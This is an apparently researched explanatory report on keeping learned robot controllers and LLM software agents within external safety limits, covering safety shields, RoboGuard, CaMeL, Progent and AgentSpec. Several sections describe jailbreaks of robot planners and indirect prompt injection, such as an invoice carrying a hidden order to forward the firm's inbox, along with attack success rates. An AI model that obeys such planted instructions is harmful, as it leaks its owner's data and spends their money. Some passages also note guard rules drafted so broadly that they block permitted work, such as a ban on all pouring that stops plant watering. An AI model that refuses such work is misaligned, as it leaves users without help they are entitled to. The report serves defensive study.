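One compromise is to keep most of the robot's path fixed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that solders cables to electric motors in a factory of the Korean firm Neuromeka. All of its authors work for the firm. An ordinary scheduler runs the cycle and uses taught movements wherever the parts are predictable. Learned controllers pick up motors lying at random angles, push soft cables into holes with less than a millimetre of clearance, and guide the soldering iron.

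The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence. An uninterrupted cycle took 159 seconds, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Over the whole run, the robot averaged 172 seconds per motor, so pauses and slowdowns, mostly for workers bringing and removing parts, seem to have added about 8%.

When a person entered an outer zone, the robot slowed to a speed that Kim and colleagues consider consistent with power and force limiting. Entering an inner zone triggered a protective stop. But the system uses a neural network to detect people in 3D laser scanner data, so the detector has the certification problems described earlier. A five-hour run is far too short to resolve them.

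### A simple controller in charge of a complex one

Using a simple component to guard a complex one is a much older idea than these models. The computer scientist Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral research Sha supervised, describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

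Sha illustrates this with sorting. A fast new sorting program may contain mistakes, but the system can easily check whether its output is in order. If the output fails the check, the system discards it and uses a slower method that has been proved correct. The final list is always in order, even if the new program is badly wrong, and the proven method guarantees a minimum speed.

The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, describes the general pattern, which combines a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple fallback that is highly reliable, and logic that checks the output and switches between them. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises the paper's argument that dividing effort among several different versions of a component can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the system combines them, and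 that a simple, reliable core for the critical functions matters more. On this view, the two branches in Universal Robots' patent are dependable mainly because each has a simple job, and secondarily because they differ.

A robot's safety controller follows much the same pattern, with a stop as the fallback. But it can't undo a movement the way a system can discard a badly sorted list, so it has to check while there is still time to stop. To do that, it must predict where the arm and the person could be by the time the arm is at rest.

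### A learned action with a verified stop

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes such a check for an arm trained by reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The agent's first actions are random, which makes the arm especially dangerous near people.

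Every 200 milliseconds, the agent chooses a target angle for each of the arm's six joints. The safety shield checks the movement every 4 milliseconds, or about 50 times per action:

1. A conventional planner calculates a smooth path from the arm's current position to the agent's target.
2. The shield takes the next short step of that path and adds a stopping path, on which the arm brakes as hard as the manufacturer allows without leaving its route.
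3. The shield calculates all the space the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through in the same time.
5. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they overlap, the arm follows the stopping path that the shield approved in the previous round.
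6. The shield keeps checking while the arm brakes, and the arm resumes once a path towards the target passes.

The arm starts at a standstill, and the shield approves a step only if the arm can follow it with an approved stop. The arm therefore always has a safe stop available, whatever the agent chooses next.

Hard braking is important because it limits how far a person can move before the arm stops. With hard braking, a joint at its top speed of 2 radians per second stops in about 0.2 seconds, during which a person could move 0.4 metres. With the gentler deceleration the arm uses in normal motion, stopping would take a second, and the person could move 2 metres.

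Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a real person walking up to a table and working with a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. In the other, the person blocked the shortest path.

| | Random targets | Person in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a dangerous collision, no shield | About 20% | Nearly all at first, about 25% later |
| Runs with a dangerous collision, with shield | None | None |
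| Reaching the target | About 65% of runs, with or without the shield | Only the agent with the shield learned to do it |

The shield helped the agent learn in the second experiment, probably because without it a collision ended the run before the agent could find a way round. With random targets, the person walked into the stationary arm in about 10% of the shielded runs. Thumm and Althoff do not count these collisions as dangerous. Most other failures happened because the person blocked the way.

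The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulation met the assumptions of the safety proof. A dangerous collision would have meant a mistake in the proof or the code. In a factory, the guarantee would depend on sensors that locate the person within a known error, drives that follow the planned path exactly, and the computer, which in the tests was a laptop. A shield in a real cell would need both a proof that correctly running software will stop the arm in time and, to meet a performance level, hardware that fails rarely and predictably.

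*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that permits some contact. When contact is possible, it slows the arm until the arm's kinetic energy is below a pain or injury limit for the body part it could hit. The limit also depends on whether the arm could trap the person. Some earlier methods ruled out trapping by assuming a fixed path, which doesn't work for a robot that chooses its own. Others assumed that every contact could trap someone, which made the arm very slow.

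The new shield uses the possible positions of the arm and the person to work out which kind of contact could happen. This matters because, in studies of edged objects that Thumm and colleagues cite, serious skin injuries began at speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move. They report that the robot stayed within the energy limits in their experiments and performed much better than with earlier methods. A motion-tracking system located the people, so the sensor problem remains.

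### Correcting the model's actions

This kind of shield either lets the arm continue or stops it. Several systems for vision-language-action models instead change the model's action only as much as needed to make it safe. *Your Model Already Knows* represents the gripper and each object as an ellipsoid and adjusts the movement so that the gripper stays clear of the obstacles. If no safe adjustment exists, the robot stops. The check covers only the gripper, so the elbow could still hit something.

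*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that covers the whole arm and treats an object in the gripper as an extension of it. This would address one of the problems with the steel bracket in the earlier example, which hung below the points that the safety controller monitored. On a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues then ran the filter on a real Franka arm while obstacles moved and people interfered.

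Even with the filter, the simulated arm hit something in about one run in 11. That is much less often than with the model alone, but still far too often for a safety function. The filter calculates the safe region from perception data, so it can only protect against what the sensors and software detect. A filter like this can reduce how often the arm approaches a hazard, but safety-rated limits still have to protect people when the filter fails.

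Corrections can also make the model perform worse. A model trained on human demonstrations has learned from uninterrupted movements. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter can push the robot into situations the demonstrations did not cover, where the model may choose worse actions. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations. If the outer limits hold, the worse actions slow the robot without making it unsafe, but it may spend much of its day stopping and starting.

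*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a design closer to Simplex. A large model interprets the images and passes a short numerical summary to a small safety module, which also receives safety signals and chooses the final action. Existing tools for formal proof cannot handle the large model, so the proof covers only the small module. The tests were navigation tasks, including one on a real wheeled robot indoors, so they do not show how the design would perform on an arm working beside someone.

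### Slow, gentle and still harmful

A robot can stay within every limit on speed, position and force and still do harm. It could pour drain cleaner instead of water into a cup, slowly and without touching anyone. It could hand someone a knife blade first, and the contact limits would not help because they cover only blunt contact. The soldering iron on Neuromeka's robot can burn a person at any speed. In two of that robot's 324 soldering operations, the software registered a cable as in place too early and the cable came loose, which broke no safety limit.

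With a fixed program, the integrator deals with such hazards in the risk assessment, because they know what the robot will pick up and where it will take it. The cell with the steel bracket became dangerous because nobody reassessed it when the workpiece changed. If a learned model lets the robot pick up whatever someone asks for, the workpiece can change every few seconds. The most dependable precaution may be to control what the robot can reach, for example by keeping knives and chemicals out of the cell.

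Researchers are also trying to write rules for these harms in ordinary language. According to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), changing what a safety filter must prevent usually means redesigning or retraining it. The paper investigates whether a single learned filter can instead follow many written rules, including some that were not in its training, and tests eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a robot has broken a rule. Such a judge could recognise a knife, which a speed monitor cannot, but it is also a learned model and can misread a scene just as the robot's own model can.

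### Checking a plan against written rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that applies written rules to a robot's whole plan before the robot carries it out. RoboGuard supervises robots that use a large language model to turn a request into a list of actions, such as going to a room and inspecting an object. Users can sometimes jailbreak such a model, which means getting past its safety training with a carefully worded prompt.

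RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a separate language model receives a description of the robot, a map of its surroundings and three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. It never receives the user's request, so the request cannot directly influence it. The model reasons step by step about what each rule means in these surroundings and writes the result as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. If the map shows a person in a corridor, for example, a formula might forbid the robot from going there.

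The second stage uses conventional software, not a language model, to translate the plan into the same logic and check it action by action. The robot carries out the plan if it satisfies every formula. Otherwise, the software substitutes a plan that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover whether the formulas are right, so the second stage will miss a hazard that the first stage overlooks.

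The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, each requested in ten wordings, in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per method of attack. RoboPAIR is a program that automatically searches for prompts that jailbreak a robot.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request made directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
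| Request inside a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prompts prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | — | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to its internal state as well | — | 5.2% |

Ravichandran and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from over 92% to below 3%, but this does not hold for the best-informed attacker. In a separate test, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. Some failures came from missing subtle meanings, such as not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

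The system also stopped all 35 harmful requests on a real robot, a small wheeled vehicle called a Jackal. Without the system, RoboPAIR had succeeded every time. With only 35 trials, a system that failed 8% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of stopping every request.

The limits on an industrial robot could prevent only some of the seven behaviours, which shows how different the two kinds of protection are. Separation monitoring could prevent a collision with a person, a programmed boundary could keep the robot out of a dangerous area, and a force limit might stop it from pushing a shelf onto someone. But none of these limits would ordinarily prevent it from looking for a weapon, finding the most harmful place for a bomb or secretly watching someone. If the robot is blocking an emergency exit, the last of the seven behaviours, a stop would make matters worse by keeping it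 in the doorway.

But RoboGuard is much less reliable than a safety function. If an attacker made one attempt an hour and 2.3% succeeded, a harmful plan would get through about every 43 hours. A safety function at performance level d fails dangerously no more than once in 114 years of continuous running. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for successful attacks and the second is for faults, but it shows why a check like RoboGuard can only supplement physical limits. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, because no formula protects a person who is missing from it.

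### When stopping means falling

Most robot arms are safe when stopped because the base is bolted down and the brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it could fall on someone if a safety controller cut its power, as it does for an arm in a category 0 stop.

A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall would release about 470 joules, some 50 times the kinetic energy of the 10-kilogram arm moving at 1.36 metres per second in the contact calculations. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could also fall onto someone more than a metre away without taking a step, so a separation distance would have to allow for the fall.

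A humanoid could stop walking and keep balancing, or it could crouch or sit down before the power goes off. Both responses need working motors, sensors and balance software when one of them may have failed. For an arm, the safety controller can cut off a faulty standard controller, but in a humanoid, some of the complicated balance software would become part of the safety function and need its own performance level. Thumm and Althoff's shield has the same difficulty, because its proof assumes that the robot is safe once it is at rest.

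Existing standards do not cover mobile industrial robots that balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, which BSI published for comment, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, also lists dynamic stability as a risk that current standards do not address.

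The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics*. These robots may have legs or wheels. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots that a person steers continuously by remote control, or hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, so Part 1 alone will not cover how to set up a humanoid beside factory workers.

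*Robotics*, from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, lists the standard as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it in Europe. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication in mid-2028. Until then, manufacturers have to justify their own choice of safe state.

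### AI inside a safety function, and beneath one

A separate set of documents covers AI in safety systems of all kinds. One of them, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and using AI to help design safety functions. It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

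The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical Indian edition, gives an example of how to classify systems by their use of AI. The robot examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that detects people and triggers a stop |
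| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but does not make decisions | A network that looks for early signs of brake wear |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | Software that proposes scanner zones |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A task model that often pushes the arm to its limits |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A task model that cannot reach or disturb the safety controller |

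The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. If the neural network that watches for people on Neuromeka's production line is in Class III, it has no recognised route to approval as a safety function. In the EU, a safety component that counts as self-evolving also needs third-party assessment.

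At level D, existing standards are enough for every class of AI. The model may even keep learning while the robot works, which the classification does not allow at the other levels. This strongly supports keeping a learned task model under conventional limits, but only if the model cannot interfere with them. For example, it must not be able to change the safety settings or delay a safety signal on a shared network.

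Even a well-separated model may belong at level C. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the speed monitor fails without anyone noticing, and 40 working hours pass before a test reveals the fault. A task program that commands a speed above the limit once in 2,000 hours has about a 2% chance of doing so in that time. A learned model that does so once an hour almost certainly will. People near the robot are therefore less safe with the learned model, even though the monitor is equally reliable in both cases. An integrator should record how often a learned model triggers the limits, and treat frequent stops as a fault to correct even when every stop works.

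The successor to TR 5469 is a series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI describes the scope as unchanged, so the series will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions placed over AI. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* is for Part 2, which gives guidance. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, a collection of examples, as a committee draft on which comments closed in April 2026. An earlier working draft was subtitled "Requirements", which would go further than TR 5469, since a technical report only informs. For now, manufacturers can work with established standards if they keep a learned model beneath conventional safety functions, but must build much of the safety case from scratch if they put it inside one.

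## How are software agents held to limits outside the model?

A software agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a database or a payment service. Like a learned robot controller, it chooses each action as it goes, so nobody can review its steps in advance. An external limit on its actions comes from something other than the model, usually ordinary code, and has to hold when the model makes a mistake or somebody tricks it.

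In indirect prompt injection, a common attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose a small firm has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and one invoice contains an instruction to forward the firm's whole inbox to an outside address. A clerk would ignore it, but the model receives its owner's request and the invoice as text in the same context, and may act on both.

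### From a proposed call to an action

To send an email, an AI model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Separate software then runs the tool. Before that happens, a check added by the developer can allow the call, change it, block it or refer it to a person. If the check blocks the call, it can return an error message so that the model can try something else.

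*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains why tool calls are a good place to check an agent. All of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them, and each call has a fixed structure, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. Code can easily compare an account number with a list of approved accounts, but it cannot easily tell whether a paragraph of reasoning is leading towards fraud.

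Writing the rules only into the model's instructions does not reliably prevent violations, according to *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from AWS AI Labs. In the study's test set, every violation uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a check also has to examine the arguments and circumstances of each tool call.

### Files, credentials, spending and approval

The table uses invented figures to show how four common kinds of limit apply to the invoice agent. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access.

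| Limit | What enforces it | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and network | The operating system or a sandbox | The agent can read one folder and connect only to the bank and the mail server | It emails out a file from that folder |
| Narrow credentials | The service the agent logs in to | It can make payments but not change the account's settings | It pays the wrong supplier |
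| Spending and rate caps | The payment service | At most €2,000 a day | It makes a false payment of €1,900 |
| Human approval | Software that waits for an answer | A person confirms each new payee | The person clicks without reading |

A spending cap limits the loss from fraud without having to detect it. If someone checks the accounts every seven days, the agent can misspend at most €14,000 before anyone notices.

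The other limits depend more on how well someone has defined them. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that users often give coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot access to a whole project directory, which can include passwords and keys. Lists of permitted paths and commands are too coarse to account for context, so an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another. Users who are asked to confirm each risky step get tired and stop paying attention to the requests.

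Developers of coding agents offer checks on individual tool calls. *ActPlane* (2026) describes the hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code and the approval policies in OpenAI's Codex as deterministic pattern matching. Such a check can refuse a command that deletes files, but if the agent runs a script that deletes them, the text of the call may contain nothing to match. *ActPlane* therefore enforces rules in the operating system, beneath the agent's tools. Pattern matching produced the right result in only 45% of 190 test runs, but these runs were designed to challenge existing checks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such checks fail in ordinary use.

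### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what untrusted text can influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of emails or documents.
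2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, a second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the fact. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

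In the invoice example, the line about forwarding the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. It also arrives too late to add a step to the plan. But an attacker could still print a false account number on the invoice, and the quarantined model would extract it. A policy can prevent this by blocking any payment whose account number came from an email instead of the firm's supplier list. It would also block the first payment to a genuine new supplier.

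*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original results, eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with malicious instructions planted in some of the material.

CaMeL reduced task completion more in newer tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This was partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers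 had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

They also found a gap in the protection when agents pass work to one another. In their example, a user asks the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never lets that text change its own plan. But it pastes the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, and that agent's privileged model treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so it adds an email to the outsider.

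The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instructions. The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attempts for each model and arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
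| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so it had little left to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in larger trials. The researchers also ran CaMeL with no policies, so the results cover attempts to change the plan but not the false account number.

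A plan made in advance works badly when the agent can only discover the next step along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind. Its own 60 tasks all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, CaMeL completed none of these tasks. DRIFT, a rival system that several of the same researchers developed, completed a third of them.

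Two successors to CaMeL do some of the checking before the program runs. *CaMeLoT* converts the plan into a diagram of every state it could pass through and tests it against rules about the order of actions, such as not disconnecting a computer from the network before a response team approves. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they would detect the missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer. If the plan fails, the privileged model receives the failing sequence and can try to repair the plan. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

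Odersky and colleagues have the agent write its actions as code in Scala, a programming language whose compiler tracks which parts of the code can use files, the network or other resources. Confidential data arrives in a wrapper, and only code without such access can process it. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects it if it could leak the data. The researchers report no significant loss in task performance.

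### Progent: permissions that can shrink but not silently grow

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

People could not write such a list for every possible request, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

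1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the permission to messages to that name.
4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model, it proposes to allow sending email.

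An SMT solver, a conventional program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, compares each new policy with the old one. If the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. The permissions therefore cannot grow in steps 2 and 4 without approval, however badly the attacker has misled the model. The approver can be a person or a fixed setting that either accepts all requests or rejects all of them.

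With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, with little change in the number of tasks completed. But these tests simulated a careless user by approving every request, so the low rates came mostly from the quality of the model's policies, and the solver's guarantee did not contribute. When the researchers reviewed the policies as a careful user would, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

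*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result may cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The objection seems to describe an earlier version, since the solver now detects any relaxation, but it still applies when approval is automatic.

Some attacks need no extra permission. If the user asks for a hotel booking, a planted review can lead the agent to choose the attacker's hotel, and the booking call will satisfy every rule. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope and removed two of them from AgentDojo before testing. Progent also does not check what the agent writes to its user. In *AgentDyn*, Progent completed only about 13% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Li and colleagues attribute its poor results to the difficulty of setting accurate permissions when there are many tools.

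### AgentSpec: written rules with a trigger and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules that people can read. Each rule has a trigger event, one or more conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a different action, or ask a language model to reconsider. The checks add a few milliseconds to tasks that take 10 to 25 seconds.

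The researchers first wrote rules by hand for a household robot agent. Before the rules were added, the agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions in ten categories of dangerous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, but it carried out none afterward. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

For an agent that writes and runs computer code, the paper reports that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. Its table shows that the rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The share exceeds 90% only if two categories are left out, in which inspection showed that the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers then examined the flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless. About one alarm in six was false, and in practice each false alarm would have interrupted a user.

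They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases. Some covered only the files named in the examples, so the agent could still delete similar ones. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. For the household agent, the paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped in one place and as the share of alarms that were correct in another. It also gives a recall of 71%, which would mean the rules missed 29% of the risky cases.

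### What the limits cost in completed tasks

An external limit makes an agent less useful when it blocks a step the task needs. The table lists the loss measured in several systems, in percentage points. The tests used different tasks and models, so the figures show the range of losses but cannot be used to rank the systems.

| System | Test | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD* (2026), refusals with an explanation | τ²-bench | −1.8 |
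| The same system, refusals without one | τ²-bench | −3.8 |
| *Sapien* (2026) | AgentDojo | −1 to −5 |
| AgentSpec, handwritten rules | Safe household tasks | −4.4 |
| *Bounded Agents* (2026) | AgentDojo | −8.6 |
| CaMeL in each agent | AssetOpsBench | −21.6 |
| Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench | −24.8 |

If a firm gives an agent 100 tasks a day, its staff would have to finish about two more tasks at the rate in the first row, and about 25 more at the rate in the last. Those 25 extra tasks could cancel most of the benefit of having an agent. Multi-CaMeL's loss was about 14 points with the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning ahead.

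Refusals reduce task completion less when the agent can recover from them. In *LEANGUARD*, agents completed 70.9% of tasks when the guard explained its refusals, compared with 72.7% without a guard, a difference small enough to be chance. When the guard refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant loss. None of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped took effect, with or without explanations. The effect on task completion varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5.

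The choice of policy can matter more than the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo with the same enforcement software and model, GPT-4o. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks under a policy based on where data came from, and 33.2% under a policy from FIDES, an earlier system that controls how information may flow.

Rules that a model writes can be too narrow. According to *Sapien*, the model may not foresee every valid way to do a task, or may leave out a tool the agent needs to look something up. If the model can only allow or forbid whole tools, it often withholds sensitive ones such as email, because allowing email would let the agent message anyone. A more detailed rule can allow email to only one address.

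A second model can also judge each call, but this can have drawbacks too. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a strict judge reduced successful attacks but also cut the share of office tasks that a small model completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. A more lenient judge did not affect the office tasks but had no detectable effect on attacks overall.

### Who writes the rules?

A limit can run outside the model and still depend on a model's judgement, because somebody or something has to write the rules.

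| System | Who writes the rules | Who can relax them during a task | What decides on each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | People, as short Python functions | Nobody | Ordinary code |
| Progent | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | A model proposes, an approver decides | Ordinary code |
| AgentSpec | People, or a model whose rules people can review | Nobody | Ordinary code, unless a rule refers the call to a person or a model |

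CaMeL's rules are the most clearly external, although a model still writes the plan they apply to. AgentSpec's rules are equally external when people write them and the response to a violation is to stop. If the response is to ask a model to reconsider, the rule determines only when that happens, and the limit is no stronger than the model's answer. The trained guard that Shang and colleagues propose is separate from the agent's model but is also a learned model. It reduced successful attacks by 40 to 44% compared with written instructions alone, leaving more than half of them.

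People also make mistakes when they write rules. *Bounded Agents* tested its enforcement layer by inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's work, as if the model had already made the call. The layer failed to prevent 18 attacks in 609 trials. Four succeeded because nobody had written a rule against a particular combination of permissions.

An attacker can influence the rules a model writes through the text the model reads, so Progent and RoboGuard both limit that text. In Progent, the model drafts the first policy from the user's request and a list of tools, before the agent has opened any document that an attacker could have altered. That policy alone, with no later updates, reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Progent also does not use the latest tool result when deciding whether the policy might need an update. RoboGuard, the system for checking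 robots' plans, instead hides the user's request from the model that writes its rules, because the user may be the attacker.

Neither arrangement would be enough for an agent that faces both dishonest users and poisoned documents, such as one that handles refunds for the public. Its rules would have to come from the organisation that runs it. Progent allows for this with fixed rules that take priority over any the model drafts, so a firm could forbid refunds above a certain amount, whatever the customer asks for or the documents contain. Only 6% of the policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, so a person could read each one, though it should be someone other than the customer asking for the refund.

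## What carries over from robots to software agents, and what does not?

Suppose a small engineering firm has a software agent that buys parts and supplies. The agent reads stock lists and staff requests, compares offers and places orders. It may spend at most 500 euros on an order and 2,000 euros a day, and it may buy only from listed suppliers. The firm's payment service, which the agent cannot change, checks all three limits before paying.

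| Limit | What it guarantees | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 euros an order | No single order costs more than 500 euros | A 1,500-euro purchase split into three orders |
| 2,000 euros a day | No day's orders cost more than 2,000 euros | 500,000 euros over 250 working days |
| Listed suppliers | No payment goes to an unknown account | Anything a listed supplier sells |

These guarantees hold even if the model misreads a price, misunderstands a request or follows an instruction an attacker hid in an offer. The payment service therefore does the same job as a robot's safety controller.

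### A quantity that needs no reading of intent

A speed monitor compares a measured value with a limit, and so does a spending cap. Neither check depends on the goal of the robot or agent. Spending is easier to measure than speed because the payment service has the exact amount, so the cap needs no margin for measurement error.

But a robot arm's speed is closely tied to the harm it can do. In the two-mass contact model, the force of a blow rises in proportion to speed. The price of an order limits only what the firm pays for it. A 30-euro seal of the wrong grade could ruin a 50,000-euro machine, and 400 euros' worth of toner is useless if the cupboard is already full.

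The caps do not measure leaked data. Suppose the agent places a 40-euro order with a supplier that also serves a competitor, and adds a delivery note explaining that the firm needs the part by Friday for a product it has not announced. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar accident with a calendar agent. A user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, disclosing the appointment. The agent had permission to read the calendar and to send email, and the harm came from combining the two.

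Doshi and colleagues propose labelling tools and data, for example as "private" or "can write to outside recipients". A simple program could then compare the labels, block private data from reaching an outside recipient, and ask the user when a label is uncertain. However, a label records somebody's judgement rather than a physical fact like a robot's measured speed, so a private file with the wrong label will pass the check.

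Sometimes a check cannot judge a command because it lacks a fact. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives an industrial example. The command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe while a light curtain is clear and unsafe when something interrupts its beams. A check that receives only the command has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Random guessing does no better, because it is also right half the time on average.

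Taukoor and colleagues tested four small language models on 15 such pairs they had built. None of the models reliably told the two cases apart without the machine's state. When the state was included, the best model judged 13 pairs correctly and the worst judged none. A conventional program that applied the rules directly got all 15 right, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so its score shows only that the information was sufficient to judge the pairs.

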